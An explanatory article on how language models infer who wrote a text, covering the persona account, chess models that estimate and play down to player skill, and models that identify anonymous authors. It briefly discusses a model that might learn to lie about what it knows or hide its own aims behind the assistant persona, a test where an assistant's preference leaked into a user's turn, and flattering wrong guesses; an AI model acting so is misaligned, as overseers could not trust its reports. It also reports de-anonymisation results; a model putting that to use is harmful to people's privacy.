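# How language models infer who wrote a text, and how far they can tell experts from people who only claim expertise

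## Why predicting text means predicting its author

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (The units are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, but the difference seldom matters.) To write, the model draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind, and people consult them about medicine, law and tax. The models learned from text by writers of every level of competence, including physicians, medical students, novelists who write about fictional physicians, and forum users who falsely claim to be doctors.

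How much trust a model's answers deserve depends partly on how well it can tell experts from people who only claim expertise, and on which clues it uses. Genuine expertise is knowledge that makes a writer's statements on a subject reliably correct. Professed expertise is expertise that a text claims or displays through credentials, tone or format, whether or not the writer has it. The two often occur together, so a credential is some evidence of genuine expertise, which is also why pretenders use credentials.

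Developers make an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they train a model on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The result, called a base model, continues documents. It has no settled habit of answering questions, and given an exam question it may well produce another one. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the replies they like and discouraging the others. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it in post-training, and researchers use it for experiments.

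Another common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. These are the long list of numbers the network produces for each word as it processes a text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to assign a category. Researchers fit the weights on examples whose category they know, then test the probe on examples it has not seen. If a classifier this simple can recover a property of the author, the network holds that information in an accessible form. The probe does not show whether the network uses the information, so researchers test that separately by altering the activations and observing the output.

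### Where the author enters the prediction

Take the words "The best thing for a fever is". A nurse, a homeopath and a writer of historical novels would finish the sentence differently, and anyone who has worked out which of them is writing can guess the next word better. As a formula:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next word | author, text so far)

The sum runs over all possible authors, or kinds of author. P(author | text so far) is how probable each author is given the text so far, and P(next word | author, text so far) is how likely that author is to write a given word next. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expression as an integral over the speaker's hidden states, such as emotions, beliefs and goals, none of which are labeled in the training data.

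Training still pushes the model to track them. For each word, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the text, and in text by many writers those frequencies follow the formula. Kang and colleagues call this an idealised limit, which assumes representative data and training run to completion.

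Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, isolates the mechanism in a toy experiment with an invented encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one list of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything on both lists, including propositions that contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles, without labels showing who wrote each one.

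Inferring the author's type makes the next proposition easier to predict. Suppose the two lists are equally long and have no propositions in common. A reader who ignores authorship gives the next proposition an even chance of coming from list A. A reader who considers authorship and has just seen four propositions from list A can rule out B-type authors, and knows that an O-type author would produce such a run only one time in sixteen. The chance that the author is A-type is therefore 16 in 17, and the chance that the next proposition also comes from list A is 33 in 34, or 97%.

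The network learned to do this. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token recovered the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. If each token was one proposition and the lists did not overlap, an ideal reader would have scored 97.9%, because an O-type author occasionally draws five propositions in a row from the same list, so the network had found nearly all the available information about the author's type. This information also affected the output. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

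Real prose is messier, but knowing the author still helps predict it. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author with a lower penalty than the other copies did, which was enough to tell all eight authors apart without error. The pattern was weaker but still present when the researchers kept only the content words, or only the function words such as "the" and "of". It mostly disappeared when they kept only the parts of speech. Because each copy learned from a single author, the result shows how much knowing the author helps prediction, but not whether one model trained on everybody's text would pick up that knowledge on its own.

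A language model has learned to infer at least one trait of authors from their text. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether the rating was favourable with 92% accuracy. When the researchers set that unit to its highest or lowest value, the network wrote glowing or scathing reviews to match.

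### From agent models to the assistant persona

The general view behind these experiments is that a language model generates text by predicting what a plausible author of the preceding text would write next. We call this the simulation account. It took shape in 2022 and has changed a good deal since. A persona is a kind of writer or character that a model can imitate, with its own style, knowledge and habits.

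Andreas makes the most cautious version of the claim, that models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of people mentioned in it, and that these representations influence what the model writes. He gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the same model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, and added that this prediction was wrong.

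Andreas concludes from this that a model trained on people who disagree about a proposition has no belief of its own about it, and that there is no reason to expect one, because the beliefs belong to the authors that the model imitates.

Also in 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus published the essay "Simulators", which gave the account its vocabulary. The trained model is the simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. Janus compared the model to a law of physics, which governs both foxes and rabbits without having the aims of either. A predictive model can likewise produce characters with any aims, and at any level of competence up to its own limit. A better model therefore doesn't necessarily give better medical advice, because if it is given the opening of a post by a bad doctor, it will imitate the bad doctor more accurately.

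*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied these ideas to chatbots. A chatbot built on a base model starts from a hidden preamble that describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the script as such a character would. The model keeps a distribution of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on, which makes it more like an improviser than an actor who has studied one part in advance.

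Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A person playing it picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot asked to "think of an object" doesn't pick one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and names an object only when the player gives up. If the player then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the model never commits to a character either, and that it is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters.

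Imitating an author can also explain why a chatbot confidently says something false. Suppose a model's training data ends before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and the chatbot confidently says that France are the champions. An honest, well-informed person would know the result or admit to being out of date. The chatbot's answer is what one would expect if it were imitating such a person just after France won in 2018, including that person's confidence, even though the answer is now wrong.

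Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, but nearly everyone now uses models that have had extensive post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the account to these models. All three authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they do not claim the basic idea as their own. In their theory, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that one.

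The assistant is another character that a base model can write, even before post-training. When the model is given a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, perhaps with sample exchanges in which the assistant behaves well, the most probable continuation is a helpful reply, so the model already works as a rudimentary chatbot. Post-training strengthens this behavior. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict reading, which they consider somewhat too strong, in which fine-tuning does little more than change the probabilities P(author | text so far). Each training example counts as evidence about the sort of character who would write such a reply, which is also how they explain why training on one narrow habit can change a model's behavior elsewhere.

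Measurements inside models support the claim that a model learns to represent many characters before it is trained as an assistant. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, and push the activations along it to strengthen the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions found early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant to a single direction. A model can drift along it, away from its usual character, under deliberate prompting or in certain ordinary conversations. According to Marks and colleagues, the same axis already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent similar human characters, and the assistant lies close to helpful professionals.

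So the assistant is a privileged persona among many. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what in these systems could count as a mind, describes it this way, whereas the older simulator view treated every character as fleeting. Kang and colleagues measured one effect of this privilege by comparing base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. Human text was about as predictable to the base models as their own output. The post-trained models' own output was very predictable to them, and human text was much less so, which fits the idea that post-training puts most of the probability on one voice whatever the context. Outside the chat format, the base-model behaviour returns. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without chat formatting, the model treated them as a line in a data file and wrote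 the rest of the file.

### Doctors and people who write like doctors

A persona close to helpful professionals has a professional manner. Whether it also has a professional's accuracy depends on how well the model separated the real ones from the rest, and Bayes' rule gives the terms of that problem:

P(doctor | clue) = P(clue | doctor) × P(doctor) / P(clue)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 posts open "As a doctor" and that doctors wrote 300 of them. A post with that opening has a 30% chance of being by a doctor. If 90% of the doctors' posts and 75% of the others have a formal tone, then doctors wrote 270 of the formal posts and other people wrote 525, so a formal post has a 34% chance of being by a doctor. If 80% of the doctors' posts and 20% of the others state a correct dose of some drug, then doctors wrote 240 of the posts with a correct dose and other people wrote 140, so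 a post with a correct dose has a 63% chance of being by a doctor.

Suppose also that doctors are right in 95% of their next statements and the other writers in 50%. The last column shows how often a model that accurately imitates this mixture of writers will be right.

| What the model can read from the post | Doctors' posts with this clue | Other posts with this clue | Chance that a doctor is writing | Next statement right |
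|---|---|---|---|---|
| "As a doctor" alone | all | all | 30% | 63.5% |
| Also a formal tone | 90% | 75% | 34% | 65% |
| Also a correct dose | 80% | 20% | 63% | 78% |

(Each of the last two rows adds only its own clue to the opening words.) Doctors use a formal tone more often than they mention the dose, but tone does almost nothing to distinguish them from pretenders, who can easily copy it and have done so. A clue's strength is its frequency among doctors divided by its frequency among pretenders, which is 1.2 for tone and 4 for the dose.

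A model can use the correct dose as a clue only if it can tell that the dose is correct. Otherwise, it has just a number followed by "mg" to go on. If both groups write such numbers equally often, the chance that the writer is a doctor stays at 30%. Recognising expertise takes some of the same expertise, so a model is likely to sort writers well on subjects where it has learned from a lot of sound text, and to rely on the writer's manner where it has not.

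Two simplifications in the example may understate how often the model is right. First, the example assumes that a pretender who got the dose right is no more reliable afterwards than any other pretender. Such a pretender is probably more reliable, so 78% may be low. Second, it assumes that the model draws its answers in proportion to their probabilities. A model that always gives the most probable answer can be right more often than the writers it imitates, because people who do not know a dose tend to get it wrong in different ways, but it loses this advantage when many of them make the same mistake.

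More pretraining on the same posts would not close the gap. A model that answered correctly 95% of the time after "As a doctor" would predict these posts worse than one that reproduced their errors at the true rate, so training would lower its accuracy. Post-training can make the model answer more like the doctors, but only by using distinctions that it has already learned or that the graders can see, and graders who cannot check a dose will reward a formal tone instead.

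### Objections to the account

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objects to calling these models imitators in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), because predicting a text can be far harder than producing it. Someone can write a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that reads the list from left to right sees each product first and would have to factor it to predict what comes next. Predicting a person's mistakes can also be harder than making them. An actress may know someone well enough to play their errors without being prone to those errors herself.

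This is correct as a claim about the training task. It refutes the inference, which some readers drew from the simulation account, that a model trained on human text could never outdo humans. It also matters for people who only claim expertise, because a model that writes a wrong dose in such a person's voice may well be able to write the right one in another voice.

The objection is weaker as a description of what happens inside a real network. Commenters replying to Yudkowsky noted that the lowest penalty imaginable is a poor guide to what a system of limited size will learn. Such a system has to use its capacity efficiently, and the most efficient way to predict a systematic mistake is often to work through the faulty reasoning that leads to it, as an imitator would. It can predict a random slip only as a spread of possibilities. On a sensible reading, the account is that the text unfolds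 as if such an author were writing, which doesn't require the network to step through a replica of the author's mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people are predictors on the same level as models are, since their brains predict the next item of sense data, but few would accept that as a full description of a person.

A more technical worry is that the same probabilities can be written as a sum over authors in more than one way. If every document in a corpus is a single word, half of them "yes" and half "no", the corpus could come from two authors, one who always writes "yes" and one who always writes "no", or from one author who tosses a coin. No amount of data would show which. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains why, for a broad class of models with hidden causes, the data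 does not determine even the number of components unless one restricts the model in advance.

This ambiguity does not harm prediction. According to *Nonparametric Statistical Inference and Imputation for Incomplete Categorical Data* (2017), the overall distribution of categorical data, such as words, is unique even where its division into components is not. Longer documents also help resolve the ambiguity. Two words from each author would distinguish the stubborn pair, who repeat themselves, from the coin-tosser, who often does not.

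One can write almost any distribution over text as a mixture of authors, so a simulation account that relies on this formula alone gives no evidence that a network contains anything like a doctor persona. A more substantive version claims that the network computes something close to P(author | text so far) and uses it. Only probes and interventions can test that claim, and they test one proposed way of grouping writers at a time. A successful probe for "doctor" shows that the distinction between doctors and other writers is available inside the network, but other groupings might work equally well.

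Marks and colleagues question their own theory by asking how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. They leave the answer open and lay out a range of views. At one end, the model is a neutral engine, like an operating system, and every goal in its output belongs to a simulated character. At the other end, the model is an alien agent with its own aims that wears the assistant as a mask. AI researchers jokingly call this agent the "shoggoth", after a monster from horror fiction. In between, post-training might add a simple switch that selects among personas in a way that serves a goal none of them has.

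Experiments by Marks and colleagues count against the strict version of the neutral engine view. They wrote a user's message that promised the assistant a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message where the user reports the toss. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. A model that only predicted what users write would not favour the outcome the assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into other voices. That would leave most of the theory intact, but such a flexible explanation is hard to refute. They also cite studies that found internal features specific to post-trained models, which in one study made up less than 1% of the total. Some of these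 features relate to refusals and to the handling of false information.

Because a model can switch between personas, its answers may not reveal everything it knows. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case Bob's "I don't know" would be sincere.

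## A chess model that estimates how good the players are

Studying experts and pretenders in ordinary prose is hard, because somebody first has to decide who the experts are. In chess, the results decide. Playing sites give each player an Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses, and moves further when the result is a surprise. The gap between two ratings predicts how a game will go:

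expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and a player rated 500 points above should score about 95%. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) puts the gap between the weakest and strongest players on one site at 2,600 points, or 13 steps of 200.

Without cheating, players can raise their ratings only by scoring better than those ratings predict, and sounding confident doesn't help. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) calls the scale "quite robust in practice" for categorising players, though one number can't capture everything about a player. Chess programs called engines, such as Stockfish, play far better than any human and can score every legal move in a position. Researchers can therefore use ratings to check how good a player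 generally is, and engines to check how good a particular move was.

A game record contains only moves, with no credentials or tone of voice. Some moves may reflect manner more than skill, since anyone can memorise a fashionable opening, but a weak player can't keep finding good moves for long.

### Estimating skill from moves alone

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. The models had 25 million and 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each model read games as strings of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. Karvonen gave them no rules, no picture of the board and no player ratings.

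The models learned to play anyway, and the larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It won more games than it lost against the weakest setting of Stockfish, rated about 1300. All 100 of the games that Karvonen sampled differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not repeating memorized games. A linear probe on its activations identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy.

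Karvonen then looked for the players' skill. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's exact rating. It was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The gap was small because most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range was usually close. Karvonen then switched to the easier task of classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050, and the probe on the larger model was right 90.5% of the time.

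A probe on an untrained network, whose weights are random, still classified the players' skill correctly 69.3% of the time, because the network's activations depend on the text and the probe can exploit crude regularities in them. Training on games reduced the errors from about 31 in 100 to fewer than 10. The model was given no skill labels, so it must have learned to distinguish skill levels because they help predict the players' moves, just as the type of author helped predict the text in Andreas's invented encyclopedia.

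The probe's 90.5% accuracy applies only to players whose ratings are far apart. It doesn't measure how well the probe can tell a 1700-rated player from a 1900-rated one, a distinction Karvonen thinks is intrinsically difficult.

### Building and adding a skill vector

Karvonen tested whether the model uses its estimate by changing the estimate and observing how the model played. To do this, Karvonen ran 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players through the network and recorded its activations between turns 25 and 35. The activations at each layer, or stage of processing, are a list of 512 numbers. Karvonen averaged the lists for each group and subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players', which largely cancels out what the two groups have in common. The result is the skill vector, which points from weak play towards strong play.

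While the model was playing, Karvonen added a multiple of this vector to its activations at several layers:

new activations = old activations + α × (strong average − weak average)

A negative α pushes the model towards weak play. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model produces illegal moves and random characters. Karvonen therefore kept to values at which more than 98% of moves stayed legal. Building the vector from the probe instead, by subtracting its "low skill" weights from its "high skill" weights, worked nearly as well.

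Karvonen tested the models against the weakest Stockfish setting, with 5,000 games for each combination. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. A draw counted as half a win.

| Model and starting position | Win rate, no change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
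| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The vector could make the models play much worse from a normal starting position, but hardly any better. Karvonen attributes this to the training data, in which the average game was played at a rating of about 1690, above the models' own level. The models were already imitating players better than themselves, and raising their estimate of the players' skill could not give them moves they were unable to find.

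The random openings cut the larger model's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding the vector raised it to 43.2%, recovering about half of the loss, which suggests that the model had not only memorised familiar patterns.

### Playing down to weak players

Karvonen suggests that the model played poorly because it was imitating weak players. A game that begins with 20 random moves looks like a game between people who can barely play, so a model that predicts their next moves should choose legal but poor ones. When Karvonen ran the probe on 4,000 such games, it classified 99.4% of them as low skill.

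Karvonen's blog post on the experiment, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, compares this with how GPT-3 used to answer nonsense questions. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 replied that there were three. A silly question in a random piece of internet text is quite likely to get a silly answer, but critics took the reply as a sign that GPT-3 understood nothing. GPT-3 could point out nonsense once a prompt had shown that such replies were expected.

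*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) had already found a similar effect in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that plays decent chess when given a game as text. Carlini took puzzle positions from real games and used a program to find a different history for each, legal but absurd, that led to the same board. The model solved about half as many puzzles with the absurd histories as with the real ones. Carlini thought of two rival explanations. The model might be adapting to players who seemed weak, or the strange moves might have made it lose track of the pieces.

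The skill vector helps separate these two explanations. It is an average difference between strong and weak play, and contains no information about where the pieces stand in a particular game. Adding it seems unlikely to help a model that had lost track of the board, so playing down probably accounts for the part of the loss that the vector reversed. (Random opening moves can also leave either side in a lost position, but that should pull the win rate towards 50%, not down to 17%.) The 99.4% is weaker evidence, because Karvonen had fitted the probe to real games and the probe had only two categories.

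Karvonen doesn't claim to know what explains the other half of the loss. The models may really be worse in unfamiliar positions, or a less crude intervention might have recovered more.

### When the model gets the rating as an input

Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as input, whereas Karvonen's models had to work out the players' skill. Tang and colleagues at the University of Toronto trained Maia-2 on 169 million Lichess games to predict the move a human would make, given the position and both players' ratings. The ratings are grouped into 11 levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Researchers can therefore change only the rating and compare the moves Maia-2 predicts for the same position.

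*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the paper that introduced the original Maia, explains that weakening an ordinary engine does not make it play like a human of the same strength. Maia-2 therefore has to reproduce the mistakes that people at each level make.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked in *Playing Dumb* what happens inside Maia-2 when it makes a beginner's mistake. One hypothesis is that the low rating makes the network represent less about the position, so that it no longer represents, for example, a threat to its queen. The other is that the network still represents the threat, but that representation has less influence on the move it picks. Both hypotheses predict the same bad move, so the moves alone can't show which is right.

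To find cases with a clear difference, Jiao and colleagues searched for positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting but finds the engine's best move at some higher setting and every setting above it. They found 1.15 million such positions, counting a move as a blunder if it lowered the winning probability by more than 10 percentage points.

They then fitted probes for 172 chess concepts, all of which a program can read off the board. Examples include whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once (a fork) and whether a pawn is pinned to its own king. Most of the concepts cover whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The probes' average accuracy was about 96%, where guessing would give 50%, and it hardly changed between beginner and expert settings. It should have been lower at low ratings if those ratings removed knowledge. Probes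 fitted at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest without adjustment.

This is good evidence against the first hypothesis, but only for simple facts about the position. Tang and colleagues had earlier fitted probes to Stockfish's overall verdict on a position, and those probes were more accurate at higher ratings. Accuracy for simple facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, did not change with the rating. A low rating may well reduce the model's knowledge of who is winning, even if the model still registers that a bishop is under attack. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts leave out planning several moves ahead.

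### Getting the good moves back

If the knowledge is still there, further training should be able to draw better moves from it. Jiao and colleagues froze the whole network except its output layer, which converts a final list of 1,024 numbers into a score for each possible move. They fine-tuned a separate version of this layer for each of 71 concepts, training it to choose the best move at every rating setting. In the lowest rating band, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

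An output layer like this one can only reweight the numbers it receives, so those numbers must already have contained the information it needed. When Jiao and colleagues trained the layer only on numbers produced at the highest rating and then applied it at the lowest, it still reached 80.0%, so it had not simply learned to correct beginners' play.

The jump is less dramatic than it looks. Jiao and colleagues chose only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest setting. (The lowest band starts at 14.4% rather than zero because it covers two settings.) Each retrained layer also had a hint that no player gets, because it learned from positions in which the right move always dealt with its own concept, for example by rescuing an attacked piece on one particular square. On positions about other concepts, these layers did worse on average than the original in every band but the lowest. So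 the experiment recovered unused information but did not produce a stronger player.

A second intervention, feature steering, changed none of the weights. Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 16,384. For each concept, they found the features that best distinguished positions with it from positions without it. They multiplied the strength of the top few by up to 20, converted the result back into activations and ran the rest of Maia-2 to get its move. This method strengthens the signal for one fact about the board, whereas Karvonen's vector pushes towards strong play in general.

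| Rating setting | Maia-2 unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept's features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features had almost no effect, so the improvement depends on which features are amplified. The accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point on average. The low-rated model apparently already represented the threat, and it made better moves when that representation was amplified.

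Such interventions do not always have such clear effects. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes a different chess network, in which a probe detects pins very well. Pushing the activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of positions but rarely its recommended move. Pushing them along a direction for a broader concept had a larger effect.

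### Where the rating takes effect

Changing Maia-2's output layer fixes its bad play, but Jiao and colleagues say that layer is not the cause. The rating enters earlier, in the attention steps, where the network controls how different pieces of information about the position combine. The output layer is the same for all ratings and never receives the rating itself, so any difference between the beginner's move and the expert's must come from differences in the numbers that reach it.

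*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examined the earlier stages in Maia-3, a newer model that also takes a player's rating as input. Maia-3 has eight layers containing a total of 128 attention heads, small units that pass information between squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time and measured how much the score of a given move changed, at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, this effect shifted to deeper layers, by an average of 0.88 of a layer for knight forks and about half a layer for forks by other pieces.

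One early head contributed about the same amount to knight forks at every rating. Two later heads contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest. At the highest rating, these two accounted for 30% of the total effect of all the heads. One of them seems to connect valuable pieces with the squares from which a knight could attack two of those pieces at once.

This suggests that the choice between "less knowledge" and "unused knowledge" is a bit too simple. At a low rating, the network may represent where all the pieces are and which are in danger, but do less to find a move that exploits the danger. Whether that counts as missing knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. Litman's results also come from a different model, Maia-3, so they don't show what happens in Maia-2, and Jiao and colleagues do not claim that unused knowledge is the only mechanism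 in Maia-2.

### Skill shown and skill declared

Karvonen's models take a game's moves as input, without a rating. Maia-2 takes a rating and the current position but not the moves that led to it, so its input contains almost nothing that could reveal a wrong rating. This caused no problems in training, because the ratings were real. But if someone entered 2000 for a beginner, Maia-2 would predict a strong player's moves. Maia-2 therefore shows what a model can do with a reliable label, but not whether a model would detect a false one.

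Testing whether a model gives more weight to the players' stated ratings or to their moves requires a prompt in which the two conflict. Carlini came close with a prompt that named the players as Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800, and then had White bring out the king on the second move, a joke opening called the Bongcloud. The model answered with the same terrible move for Black. It may have given more weight to the bad play than to the names and ratings, but Carlsen has played a real game in which both sides made this move, so the two may not have conflicted. Carlini also thought that the stated ratings made little difference in general, but did not run the comparison.

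Even an accurate rating label can't give a model skill it lacks. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million games, each with the players' ratings at the front. When they set Allie's rating label to 2500 and had it play its most probable move each time, it performed at only about 2260 against real players rated 2500. It reached 2528 when they let it search through possible continuations and gave it more search in positions where a human would stop to think.

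### What does not carry over to prose

Language models are under the same pressure to infer who is writing in prose as in chess, because the training task is the same. But prose lacks almost everything that made the chess experiments possible. No engine scores each sentence of a medical article, and no program can list the facts that its author ought to have noticed. A single number may be enough to describe a chess player's skill, but not a writer's expertise, since a good cardiologist can be hopeless at tax law. Jiao and colleagues did not test language models, and they point out that telling one to act like a beginner doesn't guarantee that it imitates a beginner accurately. Karvonen also warns that a game with fixed rules lacks the ambiguity of natural language.

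Chess ratings, which have no equivalent for web pages, also make it easy to filter training data by skill. According to an OpenAI paper that Willison (2024) quotes, the chess games used to pretrain GPT-4 came only from players rated 1800 or higher.

The skill vector would be the most tempting part of this work to copy. Karvonen could build it because the games came with player ratings, which separated strong play from weak. Doing the same for medical advice would require sorting texts by whether the advice was right, which takes a lot of expert work. Sorting them by whether the author claims to be a doctor would be much easier. The resulting vector might well make a model sound more like a doctor, but researchers would have no equivalent of Stockfish to test whether the advice had improved.

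## Working out the writer from style: an identified journalist and old bird names

Researchers can seldom measure a prose writer's expertise, but they can usually find out who wrote a text, so they can use authorship to test how much a model infers about a person from prose. A similar inference matters during fine-tuning, because a model that learns one habit of a certain kind of speaker can also pick up that speaker's other habits.

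### Naming the author of an unpublished draft

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, tests new AI models by giving them her unpublished writing and asking who wrote it. For a long time they mostly gave flattering wrong answers. On 17 April 2026 she announced, in a post that SFist quotes, that a model had got it right. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, needed only 125 words of a draft column about another country's political television, Piper writes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, her article for The Argument. She then tried texts that were less like her published work.

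| Piper's unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft column, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not given |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not given |

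Piper checked whether Claude was getting her name from her account. Claude still named her when she used incognito mode with the memory feature off, when a friend ran the test on his own computer, and when she used the API, the interface for programmers. These checks matter because account settings can change Claude's answer. When a reader tried to repeat the test, Claude kept naming other people, most of them from a list of favourite writers in the reader's account settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

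Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that one of its writers, Tom Chivers, replicated the finding with part of his 2019 book. This is a weaker test because the book was already in print, so Claude may have known the passage itself.

The subjects of some of Piper's texts were also clues to who wrote them. Few people write political columns, and she had already written about education and about competitive debating, the topic of her college essay. Subject matter was a weaker clue for the film review and the novel, since she had published nothing in either genre.

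Claude failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their real names. Given one friend's messages from a private group chat, it named Piper and another member with an online presence, both close friends of the writer. It mistook a second friend for a third. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from their social circle.

Bayes' rule can explain these near misses. It combines P(author), an author's probability before the model reads the text, with P(text | author), the probability of the text if that author wrote it. The model can estimate P(text | author) well only for people whose writing it learned from. If the real author is not among them, the probability goes to known writers with similar prose, who may well be the author's friends.

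One of Piper's readers suspected that Claude guessed her name mostly because its P(author) was high. Piper often asks models to guess an author and few other people do, so if her earlier games had entered the training data, Claude might try her name first. This would explain why Claude suggested her name for a friend's messages, but not why it named other mutual friends for other passages. It also can't explain much of newer models' results with thousands of strangers.

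### Larger tests with newer models

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access, candidate list or writing samples, and asked who wrote it. Their largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever become public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%.

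Language models can sometimes recognize writers who aren't famous and don't use their real names. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of recent comments on Reddit, a discussion site. Its accuracy was 2% for people who had not posted in that forum during the previous year and 69% for those with more than 500 posts there.

Desai and colleagues also gave the models only each person's name and asked them to rate how well they knew that person, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. We would expect this if identifying a writer depends on having learned P(text | author) from that person's other writing.

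A model doesn't need to remember that other writing if the prompt includes it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, split tens of thousands of candidate texts into groups and had a model pick the one in each group most likely to share an author with the anonymous text. The chosen texts then went through further rounds of selection. On anonymised reviews, this method found texts by the same author far more often than chance would.

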